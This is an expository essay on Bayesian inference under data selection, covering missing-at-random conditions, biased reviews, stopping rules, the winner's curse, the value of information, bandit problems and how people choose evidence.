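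Gill's preferred solution to Monty Hall needs no prior over the host's habits or the car's position. The contestant rolls a die before the show to choose her door, then switches when the host offers. Her first choice is right one time in three wherever the car is, so switching wins two times in three, provided that the host always opens another door with a goat behind it. No strategy can do better if the host hides the car at random and also chooses at random when he could open either of two goat doors. The contestant doesn't need to know how he chooses which door to open, because she picked hers at random before he opened one.

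## When the selection of a sample can be ignored

A sample also has a protocol, the process that determines which data the analyst sees. Patients miss appointments, customers leave questionnaires unanswered, and telescopes fail to register faint stars. Modeling this process in every analysis would be impractical, so statisticians want to know when they can leave it out. They call selection ignorable if leaving it out does not change the posterior.

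### Missing at random

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, gave two conditions under which a Bayesian can ignore the process that left gaps in her data. The first is that the data are missing at random, meaning that, given the values she has, the gaps she sees would have been equally probable whatever the missing values were. The second is that the parameters governing the gaps are "distinct" from those governing the data, meaning that her prior treats them as independent.

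Data can be missing at random even when the gaps are highly systematic. Suppose a doctor gives 1,000 people a cheap test for a disease, and 300 test positive and 700 negative. She sends all 300 positives for an accurate test, but only 70 of the negatives, chosen at random. The accurate test finds the disease in 150 of the positives and 7 of the negatives, or 42% of the 370 people tested. That is far too high for the whole group, because most of the people she sent had tested positive on the cheap test. But whether someone lacks an accurate result depends only on their cheap test result and the random choice, and she has every cheap test result. She can therefore estimate that half of the positives and a tenth of the negatives are ill, which gives 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10%, or 22%, for the whole group. She does not need to know that she sent one negative in ten. A colleague who received only the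 370 accurate results could not make this correction.

Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, give a short proof that the two conditions are enough. Let θ stand for the parameters of the data and φ for the parameters of the gaps. The probability of the recorded values together with the pattern of gaps is a sum over everything the missing values might have been:

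P(recorded, gaps | θ, φ) = Σ P(recorded, missing | θ) × P(gaps | recorded, missing, φ)

If the data are missing at random, the last factor is the same for every possible set of missing values. Call it g(φ) and move it outside the sum. What remains inside adds up to the probability of the recorded values alone:

P(recorded, gaps | θ, φ) = P(recorded | θ) × g(φ)

If θ and φ are independent in the prior, the posterior for both is proportional to

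[P(θ) × P(recorded | θ)] × [P(φ) × g(φ)]

The second bracket doesn't contain θ, so summing over φ turns it into a constant, which disappears when the analyst scales her probabilities to add up to 1. Her posterior for θ is therefore the same as if she had ignored the gaps. Coarsening at random is a more general version of the first condition.

The requirement of independence in the prior is easy to overlook. An inspector might think a factory is either careful, with 5% of its items defective and 10% of its records lost, or careless, with 20% defective and 50% lost. In either kind of factory, records of good and defective items are equally likely to be lost, so the data are missing at random. But if two of four records are missing, the odds that the factory is careless rise by a factor of nearly 8 before she reads the other two.

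Seaman and colleagues found that statisticians had used "missing at random" for two different conditions. Daniel Heitjan described a survey that recorded every value, although some could have gone missing, and called its data missing at random because there were no gaps. Peter Diggle disagreed because the chance of recording a value depended on the value itself. Diggle's condition is stricter because it also applies to gaps that could have occurred but did not. A Bayesian needs only the weaker condition, which Rubin also used, because she conditions on what actually happened.

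Rubin called his conditions the weakest general ones under which ignoring how the gaps arose always gives correct inferences. Ignoring this may still be harmless in a particular case where the conditions fail, and Seaman and colleagues think it is still an open question whether substantially weaker conditions would be enough for Bayesian inference. As with coarsening at random, an analyst can seldom tell from the data alone whether values are missing at random.

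### Who writes the reviews

Online reviews usually violate the condition. Suppose 80% of a shop's customers are satisfied, and half of the dissatisfied customers write a review but only a tenth of the satisfied ones do. Of 1,000 customers, the 200 dissatisfied ones write 100 reviews and the 800 satisfied ones write 80. About 56% of the reviews are negative, although only 20% of the customers are dissatisfied.

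A shopper reads 100 of these reviews, 56 of them negative, and treats them as a random sample of customers. If she starts with a uniform prior over the share of satisfied customers, her posterior mean is 45/102, or about 44%, and she gives less than a one in a thousand chance that the share is above 60%. Reading more of these reviews would make her more certain of the wrong figure. Arruda, Chervet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* that selection can become the main source of error in large studies, where random error is small.

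She can repair the calculation if she knows the response rates. Let r be the response rate of satisfied customers divided by that of dissatisfied ones. Then

odds that a review is positive = odds that a customer is satisfied × r

Here r is 0.1/0.5, or 1/5, so the odds of satisfaction are five times as high among customers as among the reviews. The odds among the reviews are 44 to 56, so about 80% of customers are satisfied.

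If she does not know r, the reviews tell her only the product on the right-hand side. Each row of this table fits the 100 reviews equally well:

| Satisfied customers write reviews | Share of customers who are satisfied |
|---|---|
| twice as often as dissatisfied ones | 28% |
| equally often | 44% |
| half as often | 61% |
| a fifth as often | 80% |
| a twentieth as often | 94% |

Her prior over r then determines the answer, however many reviews arrive. Suppose two shoppers both start from a uniform prior over satisfaction and think that r is either 1 or 1/5. The first gives 1/5 a probability of 90%, and the second gives it 10%. After a million reviews, about 44% of them positive, the first is about 85% sure that 80% of customers are satisfied, and the second is about 93% sure that only 44% are. The reviews have multiplied the odds that r is 1/5 by about 0.65 for both shoppers, and more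 reviews in the same proportion will not change those odds further. García Rasines and Young (2025), in *Sampling models for selective inference*, describe a model with a completely unknown selection rule as "highly non-identifiable", meaning that many values of its parameters predict the same data.

Knowing how many customers stayed silent helps a little. If 80 of 1,000 customers wrote positive reviews and 100 wrote negative ones, the satisfied share must lie between 8% and 90%. The shop could make this range much narrower by phoning a random sample of the other 820, provided they answer.

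Arruda and colleagues model the selection in health surveys. They simulate a population, apply the selection they believe took place, and train a neural network to infer the population's properties from the resulting sample. They tried this on a five-round survey of coronavirus antibodies in Munich, in which more test results were missing in later rounds. The usual remedy is weighting, which counts participants more heavily if people like them were less likely to enter the sample. On 1,000 simulated data sets, the network's estimates were closer to the true infection rate than the weighted estimates, which left out everyone whose test result was missing. On the real data, the network's estimates were 5.96% in the third round and 11.73% in the fifth, compared with 6.70% and 11.19% from weighting.

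They also tested whether the real data looked like data from their simulator, and found no discrepancy. This makes errors that would show up in the sample less likely. But no such test could distinguish between the rows of the table above, because they all predict the same reviews.

### Eddington's net

Weighting also fails if some members of the population have no chance of entering the sample. In a 1939 book, the physicist Arthur Eddington imagined an ichthyologist who casts a net with a two-inch mesh, examines the catch and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. An onlooker objects that the net could not have caught smaller ones, and the ichthyologist replies that anything his net cannot catch is outside the scope of ichthyology. Eddington remarked that the ichthyologist could have reached his conclusion by examining the net.

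The ichthyologist could compare his conclusion that all sea creatures are longer than two inches with the hypothesis that half of them are shorter. If he treats 100 creatures from the net as a random sample, the likelihood ratio in favor of his conclusion is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. But every creature in the net would be longer than two inches under either hypothesis, so the correct ratio is 1 (unless he can infer something from the size of the catch about how many escaped). To estimate the number of small creatures, he would have to assume something about the ones he never sees, such as that lengths follow a bell curve whose upper part is in his net.

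The ichthyologist also concludes that all sea creatures have gills. The mesh does not sort creatures by whether they have gills, so the catch is good evidence about those longer than two inches. To extend the conclusion to smaller creatures, he needs a prior belief that having gills does not depend on size.

### Five hundred detections and 56 follow-ups

Astronomical surveys resemble the net because they miss objects that are too faint. A large survey can also produce more candidates than anyone can examine closely, so observers choose some for follow-up, often with incomplete information. Nobody could write down the rule they use, but *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt You* (Essick and Farah, 2026) shows that this is unnecessary.

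In one of Essick and Farah's simulations, a quantity varies among objects along a bell curve with an unknown mean and spread. A survey measures it roughly and detects 500 objects, 56 of which are then measured much more precisely. Objects with high rough measurements were far more likely to be chosen for the precise measurement, so the 56 are a biased sample. Essick and Farah still obtained a posterior centered on the true mean and spread without modeling how the 56 were chosen.

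The follow-up decisions don't affect the posterior, for the same reason as in Rubin's proof. The probability of the whole catalogue includes a factor for each object, equal to the chance that observers would follow it up (or leave it alone) given its rough measurement. This factor depends only on the rough measurement, which is in the catalogue, so it is the same under every hypothesis about the population and cancels when we normalize the posterior.

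To check this, Essick and Farah generated 1,000 catalogues of 500 detections each and applied seven follow-up strategies to them, including following up nothing, everything, a random half, and the 50 objects with the highest or lowest rough measurements. Under each strategy, the calculated ranges contained the true values about as often as they should.

Another simulation modeled the search for stars with dark companions. The survey listed 1,396 candidates, and observers followed up the 100 that looked most promising. Stars with dark companions made up 74% of those 100, 21% of all the candidates and 7.4% of the underlying population. The estimate for the population was 3.9%, with a 90% range from 1.5% to 9.3%.

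Astronomers still have to model detection. They can ignore how objects were selected for follow-up because the rough measurements behind those decisions are all in the catalogue. Detection also depends only on an object's rough measurement, but nobody has that measurement for the objects the survey missed.

An astronomer does not have to model how she chooses what to follow up if she bases the choice only on recorded data, which can include the results of earlier follow-ups. But if she discards any follow-up results because of what they show, she has to model that decision. If the candidates include other kinds of objects, she has to model those too. Essick and Farah do not know how much a poor model of these other objects would distort the estimate.

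### When to stop tossing

Deciding when to stop collecting data is a kind of selection too, because it determines which observations nobody makes. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin 12 times and gets three heads, the last of them on the final toss. She may have planned to make 12 tosses, or she may have planned to continue until the third head. If the coin's bias is x, the probability of the result is

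220 × x³(1−x)⁹ if she fixed the number of tosses

55 × x³(1−x)⁹ if she fixed the number of heads

The numbers differ because there are 220 ways to place three heads among 12 tosses, but only 55 if the last toss must be a head. The factor of 4 between the two likelihoods is the same for every x, so it cancels from the posterior. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is 4/14, or about 0.29, under either plan.

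This is an instance of the likelihood principle. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) state in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that likelihoods that differ only by a constant multiplier should lead to the same inferences. Significance tests violate this principle because they depend on how probable a result at least as extreme as the observed one would be if the coin were fair. A fair coin has a 7.3% chance of giving three or fewer heads in 12 tosses, and a 3.3% chance of needing 12 or more tosses to give three heads. At the customary 5% threshold, the same tosses are therefore significant evidence against a fair coin only if the experimenter was waiting for the third head.

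An experimenter who keeps tossing a coin until the data suit her can less easily fool a Bayesian audience than one that relies on significance tests. If she runs a significance test at the 5% level after every toss of a fair coin, she is certain to get a significant result eventually. But the likelihood ratio in favor of any particular rival hypothesis averages 1, and it still averages at most 1 if she stops as soon as it reaches 20. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20.

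A stopping rule can be ignored if each decision to stop depends only on the coin tosses so far. If the experimenter stopped because of what she learned by secretly weighing the coin, her stopping would be evidence about its bias.

The plan can also affect the result through the prior. Harold Jeffreys (not the Richard Jeffrey whose rule handles uncertain evidence) proposed a prior that gives consistent answers however one describes the unknown quantity, for example as a cube's length or its volume. The prior's density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how well an experiment is expected to distinguish nearby values of that quantity, so a different experiment can require a different prior.

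| Plan | Jeffreys's prior is proportional to | Posterior mean after 3 heads in 12 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Make 12 tosses | 1/√(x(1−x)) | 0.269 |
| Toss until the third head | 1/(x√(1−x)) | 0.240 |

The difference is small and fades with more data. After 300 heads in 1,200 tosses, both means are 0.250 to three decimal places. A subjective Bayesian would still object that an opinion about a coin should not depend on when someone intends to stop tossing it. If the plan were evidence about the coin, it would probably be evidence that the experimenter doesn't expect heads to be very rare, since she is willing to wait for three of them. Yet Jeffreys's prior for that plan gives more weight to biases near zero, where heads are rare.

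### Reporting only striking results

Researchers often decide what to report after seeing their results. If a company tests many drugs and reports the one with the highest score, that score will probably exceed the drug's true effect. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Frequentists correct their estimates for it because they judge a method by how often it would be right in repeated use.

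The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that for a Bayesian, "no further adjustment for selection is required" (quoted in Rasines and Young, 2020, *Bayesian Selective Inference*). Her posterior is already conditional on all the data, and the data determine which drug scored highest. Dawid found this paradoxical because Bayesian answers often match uncorrected frequentist ones that are generally considered wrong. He attributed the paradox to the priors that produce this match.

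A simulation in Yekutieli's *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) illustrates this point. It used 100,000 quantities, most of them close to zero, each measured once with random error. Yekutieli selected the 932 most striking measurements and calculated a 95% credible interval for each, a range with a 95% posterior probability of containing the true value. With the correct prior, the one that had generated the quantities, the intervals contained the true value for 95.3% of the selected quantities. With a flat prior, intervals contained the true value for 95.1% of all 100,000 quantities but only 65.4% of the selected ones. For one selected measurement of 3.40, the flat prior gave an estimate of 3.40 and the correct prior gave 1.68. An agent who knows that most of the quantities are close to zero already expects a high measurement to be partly due to random error.

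Rasines and Young explain that a flat prior treats large effects as likely, and that selection hardly distorts the measurement of a large effect. A flat prior therefore isn't neutral here, because an analyst who uses it has in effect assumed that selection requires little correction.

Yekutieli also argues that some cases need a correction even with the right prior. In his example, students' abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An exam measures ability with an error that also has a standard deviation of 1, and students who score above 0 enter college. A professor should estimate the ability of a college student who scored 1 as 0.5. In a second case, each high-school student retakes the exam until one score is above 0, and a teacher sees only that score. The teacher should estimate the ability of a student who scored 1 as 0.10. The estimates differ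 because the professor's student had only one chance, so getting in is itself a sign of ability, while all of the teacher's students eventually pass, whatever their ability.

Suppose a drug is equally likely to be effective or useless. A trial gives a striking result half the time if the drug is effective and 5% of the time if it is useless. The company publishes one trial and says only that the result was striking.

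| What the company did | Chance of a striking result to publish, if effective | If useless | Probability that the drug is effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran one trial | 50% | 5% | 91% |
| Ran trials until one was striking, up to 20 | nearly 100% | 64% | 61% |
| Ran trials until one was striking, without limit | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Dawid's argument applies to the top row, even if the company tests a thousand drugs once each and publishes only the striking trials. In the other rows, some trials of the same drug are missing because of their results, so the reader has not seen all the data. Yekutieli's distinction is therefore about the protocol, which ordinary conditionalization can take into account, as in the Monty Hall problem.

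Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, make the same distinction for online experiments at Meta. No correction is necessary if each experiment tests a different change to a product and the company estimates the effects of the changes it launched, but one is necessary if the company tests the same change several times and uses only the experiments that passed. Mudd and colleagues (2025) compared estimates from 167 experiments with repeat runs of the same experiments. Their method, which pulls each estimate toward zero by an amount that depends on the experiment, reduced the average error by about a fifth compared with the unadjusted estimates.

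The distinction can be harder to apply than these examples suggest. Senn (2008) recast Dawid's paradox with drugs from a common class, so that results for one are evidence about the others, and found that the conclusions had a "disturbing dependence" on the prior. Yekutieli gives a version with two drugs that scored 0 and 2. If their effects are independent in the prior, the estimate for the winner is 0.4. If half of the variation in their effects is common to the class, the estimate is 0.384, because the loser's poor score is slight evidence against the winner. The fact that the drug won makes no further difference. Yekutieli thinks that specific drugs, unlike batches of one drug, usually call for a correction, which would lower 0.4 to 0.164. But that figure applies to an experimenter who retests the same two drugs until the second one wins. If she ran a single comparison and would have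 reported whichever drug won, 0.4 is right because no results are missing.

Published research often resembles the lower rows of the table. García Rasines and Young describe several teams that independently study an effect that is zero and publish only if an initial test comes out positive. If 100 teams each ran one trial of the useless drug, about five would get a striking result. A reader who saw only those five reports and ignored how they were selected would multiply the odds that the drug is effective by 10 for each, or by 100,000 in all. If she also saw the other 95 results, she would be practically certain that the drug is useless. The company or the teams may know how many trials took place when the public does not. *A selection bias conflict and frequentist versus Bayesian viewpoints* discusses whether a drug company and the public should then draw different conclusions from the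 same published result. On the Bayesian account they should, because they have different evidence.

Some statisticians would correct for selection by default. *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection* (Harville, 2022) questions the conventional view and considers an alternative posterior that accounts for selection. Rasines and Young recommend dividing the likelihood by the probability that the result would be selected, because it is often unclear which sampling process took place. They also show by simulation that uncorrected 90% intervals can miss the true value far too often when selection usually screens out that value, even if the prior is reasonable. They grant that the intervals are still right on average over the prior, but expect most Bayesians to find this behavior too extreme. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) argues that the choice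 of method should depend mainly on which kind of error matters for the inference.

They also disagree about uninformative priors. Yekutieli would use the same prior with or without selection, since the decision to report only certain results gives no information about the quantity being estimated. Rasines and Young would choose a new prior for each selection rule, because the good properties of such priors depend on how the data arise. The disagreement over Jeffreys's prior is the same, except that it concerns a stopping rule instead of a reporting rule.

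Correcting for selection by default guards against hidden trials, but it discards evidence when there are none. In the top row of the drug table, the correction would divide 50% by 50% and 5% by 5%, so a result that favors the drug by 10 to 1 would count as no evidence. A reader who doesn't know how many trials the company ran would do better to put a prior over the rows, as the clever arguer's listener did over the number of signs the arguer had examined.

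## Choosing what to observe next

An astronomer who uses recorded data to pick stars for follow-up can leave her choice out of the calculation, but she still has to decide which stars to observe. Bayesians treat this like any other decision. For each observation she could make, she lists the possible results and works out what she would believe and do after each one. She then averages the expected value of those actions, weighting each result by the probability she now gives it. The value of information is this average minus the value she expects if she acts without observing.

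### What a test is worth

The medical test described earlier is positive for 90% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones. If treatment gives an ill patient 4 units of benefit and does 1 unit of harm to a healthy one, treating is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 20%.

| Prior | Posterior if positive | Posterior if negative | Best choice without the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
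| 1% | 15.4% | 0.1% | Don't treat | 0 |
| 10% | 66.7% | 1.2% | Don't treat | 0.315 |
| 50% | 94.7% | 9.5% | Treat | 0.275 |
| 90% | 99.4% | 48.6% | Treat | 0 |

In the first and last rows, neither result would change the doctor's decision, so the test is worth nothing to her. Two doctors with priors of 1% and 10% therefore disagree about whether to run the test, before they have a result to interpret.

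The value is never below zero. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds for any free observation, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out his proof. Let H₁, H₂ and so on be the hypotheses, E₁, E₂ and so on the possible results, and u(a, Hᵢ) the utility of act a if Hᵢ is true. Define

g(a, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) × P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) × u(a, Hᵢ)

This is the part of the expected utility of a that comes from cases in which the result would be Eₖ. An agent who acts without looking has to choose one act for all these cases, so the most she can expect is

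maxₐ Σₖ g(a, k)

If she looks first and sees Eₖ, Bayes' theorem gives act a an expected utility of g(a, k) / P(Eₖ), and she chooses the act for which this is highest. To average over the results she multiplies by P(Eₖ), which cancels, so she can expect

Σₖ maxₐ g(a, k)

The second quantity is at least as large as the first, because choosing the best act separately for each result can't do worse than using one act for all of them. The two are equal only if a single act is best whatever the result.

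Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. If probability is a logical relation between evidence and hypothesis, a probability based on less evidence is just as correct. Good replied that consulting evidence one already has is a free observation, which gives Carnap's requirement of total evidence a practical justification. Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a forerunner of the argument in 1931. Frank Ramsey had proved a version in an unpublished note in the 1920s.

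### When it can be better not to look

Good's theorem concerns what the agent expects under her own prior. Out of every thousand people tested, the doctor with a prior of 10% will treat 45 healthy people she would not have treated without the test.

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* states further assumptions. Looking must not change the thing observed, as it does in an Abbott and Costello film he recalls, where Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. The agent must also be certain that she will conditionalize on the result and then choose the best act. Someone who expects to panic at bad news might do better not to hear it. But the observation doesn't have to make the agent certain of anything, because the theorem extends to Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence.

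The proof also assumes a decision theory that does not treat the agent's act as evidence about the state of the world. This assumption matters in Newcomb's problem, where a person may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted that the person would take only that box. Evidential decision theory values an act by what one would expect on learning that one had done it, so it recommends taking only the opaque box. Suppose the predictor offers a peek inside the opaque box and is just as reliable about people who receive this offer. Skyrms argues that an evidential decision theorist will refuse, because she knows that she would take both boxes after peeking, which would be evidence that the opaque box is empty. Schwarz uses a similar case in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* and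 calls Good's conclusion "clearly false".

A different objection concerns the partition. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, imagine an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in 60 directions. A glance reveals the direction only to within one place, so if the hand is at 52, the agent learns that it is at 51, 52 or 53. For 60 cents each, she can buy a bet that pays $1 if the number is odd and another that pays $1 if it is even. Before looking, she thinks odd and even are equally likely, so she buys neither. After looking, she is 67% confident that the number is odd, because two of the three remaining numbers are, so she buys the bet on odd and loses. Wherever the hand is, she buys the losing bet, so she knows beforehand that looking will cost her 60 cents.

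If she could also take into account that this was exactly what she learned, she would infer that the hand is at 52, since no other position gives the same evidence. The Monty Hall contestant does something similar when she conditionalizes on what the host did. But Ahmed and Salow think the agent's eyesight is too poor for her to know exactly what evidence she has. Some philosophers insist that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow leave this open, but if the principle "look when looking is free" depends on the answer, it is less obvious than it seems.

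*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under plausible decision theories, the theorem also fails for agents who hold a range of probabilities. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and an agent's probability that some unfamiliar company made a profit is the whole range from 0 to 1. A friend offers to tell her whether the coin and the company match (heads and a profit, or tails and no profit). Either answer will change her probability for heads from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. If she refuses any bet that looks bad under some probability in her range, then before hearing the answer she would accept a bet that wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails, but afterwards she would refuse it. She may therefore prefer not to hear the answer.

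### Expected information gain

A scientist may not have any particular decision in mind. For such cases Lindley proposed a measure in 1956, to be used when the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". It starts from entropy, which measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is measured here in bits. Two equally probable hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the possible posteriors, with each posterior weighted by the probability of the result that leads to it. Statisticians now widely use this measure to design experiments, according to *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026).

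The expected gain is never negative, but a particular result can leave the agent less certain, as when a negative test moves a doctor from 90% to 48.6%. A gain in information may also have no practical value. For the doctor with a prior of 1%, the test has an expected gain of about 0.03 bits, but it can't affect what she does.

Changing either the prior or the aim can reverse the ranking of two experiments. Suppose a machine has stopped because of a fault in its pump, its valve or its wiring, and there is time to check only one part. The check will show for certain whether that part is faulty. Clara's probabilities are 50% for the pump, 10% for the valve and 40% for the wiring. David's are 10%, 50% and 40%.

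| Who asks, and what they want to know | Gain from checking the pump | Gain from checking the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Clara: which part is faulty? | 1.00 bits | 0.47 bits |
| David: which part is faulty? | 0.47 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Clara: is it the valve? | 0.11 bits | 0.47 bits |

Clara should check the pump and David the valve, although they want to know the same thing. But if only the valve is under guarantee, and Clara just wants to know whether to send the valve back, she should check it instead of the pump.

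*Optimal experimental design* (2024) gives a more realistic example. A substance spreads and drifts from a source at an unknown place, and a researcher can place one sensor. The best position for locating the source differs markedly from the best position for predicting the later concentration at a given point. Data can also be much more informative about a parameter than about the next observation. If someone tosses a coin repeatedly, starting from Laplace's even prior, the information she gains about the coin's bias grows without limit, but no number of tosses can give her more than about 0.28 bits about the next one. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (2011) finds that the gap between information about the parameter and information about the prediction grows rapidly with sample size when the observations are independent once the parameter is known.

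All these calculations depend on the agent's model. In *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) consider this unavoidable, because the agent is reasoning about data she doesn't have yet. They add that rougher methods can work better when nobody can build an accurate model. In the extreme case, Clara assigns a prior of zero to the valve being faulty. She then expects to learn nothing by checking it, so her calculation gives her no reason to check.

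### The better option, abandoned

An agent can also stop gathering evidence without having ruled out any possibility. Statisticians study this in bandit problems, where someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates and learns about an option only by using it.

Suppose an agent knows that one option succeeds 45% of the time. The other succeeds 70% of the time, but she doesn't know this and starts from a uniform prior over its success rate. She is short-sighted, meaning she always chooses the option she thinks is more likely to succeed on the next try. Her initial estimate for the unknown option is 1/2, so she tries it. If it fails, her estimate falls to 1/3 by Laplace's rule, and she switches to the known option. The known option's results are not evidence about the other one, so her estimate stays at 1/3 and she never switches back.

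About 41% of such agents give up the better option for good. For 30%, the first try fails and they stop there. Others have a success and then two failures, which lowers their estimate to 2/5, or have a run of failures later. None of them updated incorrectly. An agent who stops after one failure still thinks there is about a 30% chance that the unknown option is better. The convergence theorems don't apply to her, because they assume that relevant observations keep arriving.

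Agents who overestimate the unknown option keep using it and discover their error, while those who underestimate it enough to leave stop getting the data that would correct them. The long-run estimate therefore averages about 56% across all agents, below the true rate of 70%. An agent's expected posterior still equals her prior, because that expectation averages over every success rate she thinks possible. If the unknown option succeeded only 10% of the time, she would usually drop it after one failure with an estimate of 1/3, which is too high. Such overestimates balance the underestimates, but they do her no harm because she is right to avoid the option.

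### Patience and the cost of learning

A more patient agent would accept some failures for the sake of what she might learn. Economists represent patience by a discount factor. If the factor is 0.9, a success on the next try is worth 90% as much as one now.

She learns nothing new from the known option, so she has to decide when to stop trying the unknown one. *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) explains that once the known option becomes the best choice in a problem of this kind, it remains so. The unknown option's Gittins index is the success rate a known option would need for her to be indifferent between the two. With a discount factor of 0.9, she should try the unknown option again after one failure but give up if it fails twice at the start, which happens to 9% of agents. With a factor of 0.99, she should give up after at most five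 initial failures, a start that about one agent in 400 has. Greater patience makes this outcome rarer, but no discount factor below 1 rules it out, because after enough failures the chance that the unknown option is better becomes too small to justify another try.

According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), the economist Michael Rothschild proved in 1974 that a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices and follows the optimal policy may never learn how her customers respond to them. Andrew McLennan later found examples of the same problem when the seller can choose any price in a range. These results depend on discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) cites a 1981 proof that the optimal rule leads to complete learning in a setting without discounting.

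One can argue that the patient agent was right to stop. Good's theorem covers free observations, but each time she tries the unknown option, she gives up a 45% chance of success. If she could watch someone else use it without giving up that chance, the theorem would imply that she should watch. She knew from the start that she might end up with the worse option, and she judged that reducing this risk would mean giving up too much.

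This is a good defence of her choice, but she used her own prior to calculate what she would gain and lose by learning. Suppose a second agent with the same patience starts out as pessimistic about the unknown option as the first agent was after two failures. The second agent never tries it, so she never tests her prior. A policy that is optimal under a prior can also do worse than other policies at particular success rates.

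Harrison and colleagues give an example in which an agent keeps observing but learns nothing. A seller knows that the probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both formulas give 50% at a price of 1, so she can't learn from sales at that price which is correct. If she gives the second formula a probability of 2/3 and maximizes her expected revenue from the next customer, she will charge 1. She will keep charging 1 no matter how many customers come, although the best price is about 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second.

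Learning would cost the seller little in this case. Harrison and colleagues describe two variants of the short-sighted policy whose total expected loss, compared with a seller who knows the right formula, stays below a fixed limit however long she sells. A seller who expects many customers therefore can't easily use the cost of learning to justify staying ignorant.

### Which insurance claims to investigate

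Insurers usually investigate the claims that are most likely to be fraudulent according to their model, and they find out for certain whether a claim is fraudulent only if they investigate it. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) ask in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* whether an insurer who updates correctly on these results will learn what distinguishes fraudulent claims from legitimate ones.

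They first prove that the insurer can ignore how it chose claims when it updates, as long as it chose them using only past results. Given those results, the probability of choosing a particular claim does not depend on the unknown weights used to predict fraud from a claim's characteristics, so that probability cancels from the updating formula, as in Rubin's proof for missing data.

Revelas and colleagues stress that selection still affects how the posteriors behave over time. The updating formula is the same whether the insurer investigates random claims or only suspicious ones, but the claims that enter it are different. They prove that the insurer's posterior will concentrate on the true weights if the infinite sequence of investigated claims and their results would be enough to determine those weights. The theorem does not establish which selection methods meet this condition.

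Two methods were tested in simulations of 1,000 investigations, and each simulation was repeated 50 times. Each claim had two characteristics with values between 0 and 1, and both characteristics had a true weight of 1. The prior was centered on weights of 2 and 1. An insurer that always investigated the claim most likely to be fraudulent chose claims with both characteristics at their maximum. The results from such claims depend only on the sum of the weights, so the insurer learned the sum but not the individual weights, and its estimates of them settled on wrong values.

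The prior assigned equal uncertainty to both weights, so learning that they add up to 2 and not 3 should lower each by about half a unit, to roughly 1.5 and 0.5. The difference between them is still 1, as it was before the first investigation. The insurer will therefore consider a claim with only the first characteristic more suspicious than one with only the second, although the two claims are equally likely to be fraudulent.

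With the other method, the insurer chose claims at random, with probabilities proportional to how likely it thought each claim was to be fraudulent. It investigated a variety of claims, and its posterior concentrated around the true weights.

Revelas and colleagues have not proved that this method always works. They conjecture that a method is consistent if the investigated claims vary enough for the data to separate the effects of the characteristics, and if the pattern of this variation stabilizes in the long run. Their simulations fit the conjecture. Proofs exist for some other problems. For example, *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) proves that the agent's uncertainty about the options shrinks to zero under one randomized rule.

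In the simulation, the usual method did not cause the insurer to miss fraud, because the claims it investigated were the most likely to be fraudulent. The wrong weights would matter on a day when no claims of that kind arrived and the insurer had to rank the others. Random selection has the immediate drawback of sometimes sending investigators to claims that are probably honest.

### How people choose what to look at

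People face many choices like the one between the 45% option and the unknown one. Jerker Denrell, who studies organizations, has argued that we tend to avoid people and activities after bad experiences, so we lose the chance to correct a bad first impression that was mistaken. We correct mistaken good impressions more often, because we go back to people and activities we liked. On this account, negative impressions can persist even if everyone interprets their experiences correctly.

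Kaanders et al., in *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, studied a different tendency: people look longer at what they have already chosen. The analysis of their first experiment included 28 participants. They saw two patches of dots for 0.7 seconds each, judged which had more dots, and rated their confidence. They then had four seconds to view the patches again, one at a time, switching as they liked, before choosing again.

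The task required comparing the two patches, so splitting the time evenly would have suited it. But participants spent more time on the patch they had chosen, and the difference grew with their confidence. The larger the difference, the less likely they were to change their minds.

The second experiment, with 18 participants in the analysis, used an eye tracker and added a condition in which the experimenters controlled the viewing times. In two-thirds of these trials, one patch appeared for three times as long as the other. The earlier results recurred when participants controlled their own viewing, but when the experimenters controlled it, longer viewing of the chosen patch no longer made people less likely to change their minds. After adjusting for the number of dots, a measure of how much looking at a patch favored choosing it averaged 0.148 under free viewing and 0.016 under controlled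 viewing.

Kaanders et al. conclude that evidence has more influence on people when they choose it themselves. They also offer a model in which people treat their own first choice as additional evidence. A Bayesian who did this while still having the evidence behind that choice would count that evidence twice.

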